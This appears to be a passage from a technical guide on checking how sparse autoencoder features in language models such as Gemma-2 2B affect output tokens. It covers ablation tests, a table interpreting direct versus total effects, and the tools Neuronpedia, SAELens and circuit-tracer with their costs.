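The explanation needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to build it. If the tracing suggests that the later feature promotes B only when the text is also about law, the test could use 40 new prompts that activate the SAE feature, 20 about law and 20 about other subjects. If the explanation is right, the SAE feature's total effect on B should be about +1.9 in the first group and +0.1 in the second. If the token list is right, the main effect should be on A in both groups.

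The experimenter should record the predictions before running anything, and ideally someone else should write the prompts. If each prediction is whether A or B gains more, guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.

One can also swap part of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues repeated the test on the capital of the state containing Dallas in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The top answer changed from "Austin" (probability 0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303). These changes to the activations were much larger than anything in ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how strongly the features normally act. Ablating the features at their natural activations tests that better.

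The result applies to one SAE. Bal's second run used the same settings but produced different counts of inactive matches, so a newly trained SAE needs its own checks.

### What each pattern of results means

| Direct effect | Total effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear on the listed tokens | Similar in size and order in most texts | The list is right |
| Favours the listed tokens | Same tokens, but hardly larger than for the controls | The list is right, but the effect is weak |
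| Clear on the listed tokens | Close to zero or reversed, because later components write the opposite | The direct effect is cancelled |
| Close to zero on the tokens that change most | Clear, and it disappears when a later component is held fixed | The effect is indirect |
| Same tokens in every text | Different tokens or signs in different texts | The effect depends on context |
| Small while the final size is fixed | Much larger when the size can change, with little change in the order of tokens | The feature acts through normalisation |

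A feature can fit several rows at once. In the invented example, the direct effect on A is mostly cancelled and the effect on B is indirect. If B gains only in texts about law, the indirect effect also depends on context.

A weak effect can have more than one explanation. Liu and Deng note that a larger dictionary may split one role between several features, each with a fraction of the original effect. If three features each contribute a third of a 1.5-logit effect, ablating one changes the logit by only 0.5. Jointly ablating features with similar decoder directions would reveal the full effect and can also find backups.

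Comparing texts where the feature activates at similar strength can show whether its effect depends on context. If the tokens it promotes still differ between those texts, no single list of tokens will describe the feature.

### Tools and what they cost

| Task | Tool | What it provides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list and example texts | Neuronpedia | Top and bottom tokens, activating texts and automatic labels | A web browser |
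| Check activations and run ablations | SAELens | SAE activations, and hooks for changing them during a run | Open-source software and enough computing power to run the model |
| Trace causes and later readers | circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs and interventions on transcoder features | About 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B, and up to 40 GB for larger models |

Neuronpedia is enough for writing down the prediction, but computing the full distribution, the direct effect in context and the agreement measures requires a short script. For Gemma-2 2B, a single multiplication by a matrix with about 590 million entries gives all the logit weights of one feature and takes well under a second on a GPU.

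SAELens can attach an SAE to a running model. Its documentation describes an option that adds the reconstruction error back, so the model's output stays the same until you change a feature. With the option off, the model runs on the reconstruction alone. The two settings correspond to the two ablation baselines.

Testing 200 texts with one baseline run, one ablation and 20 controls each takes 4,400 short runs. On one GPU, these should take minutes for a model with 2 billion parameters. Storage can be a bigger problem, because Gemma-2 produces roughly 256,000 logits per position. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by saving the difference between the two runs just before the unembedding, which is 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2 2B, and calculating the logits from it later.

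circuit-tracer can run Gemma-2 2B on a free Google Colab GPU. Neuronpedia also offers it in the browser for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, including interventions. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for more models, among them GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. That package comes from a different code repository than the one Hanna and colleagues name, so it is worth checking which version one is installing.

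Standard graphs don't explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that use Lorsa, a method for splitting attention layers into sparse units, and QK tracing, which follows the features behind an attention pattern. These graphs are better when the split by path suggests that the feature acts through an attention head.

Manual work will probably take more time than computation. Hanna and colleagues describe labeling features and grouping them into a readable circuit as highly manual, and they know of no established way to combine graphs for single prompts into one account of a task. When checking many features, it makes sense to run the ablations on all of them and trace circuits only for those whose direct and total effects disagree.
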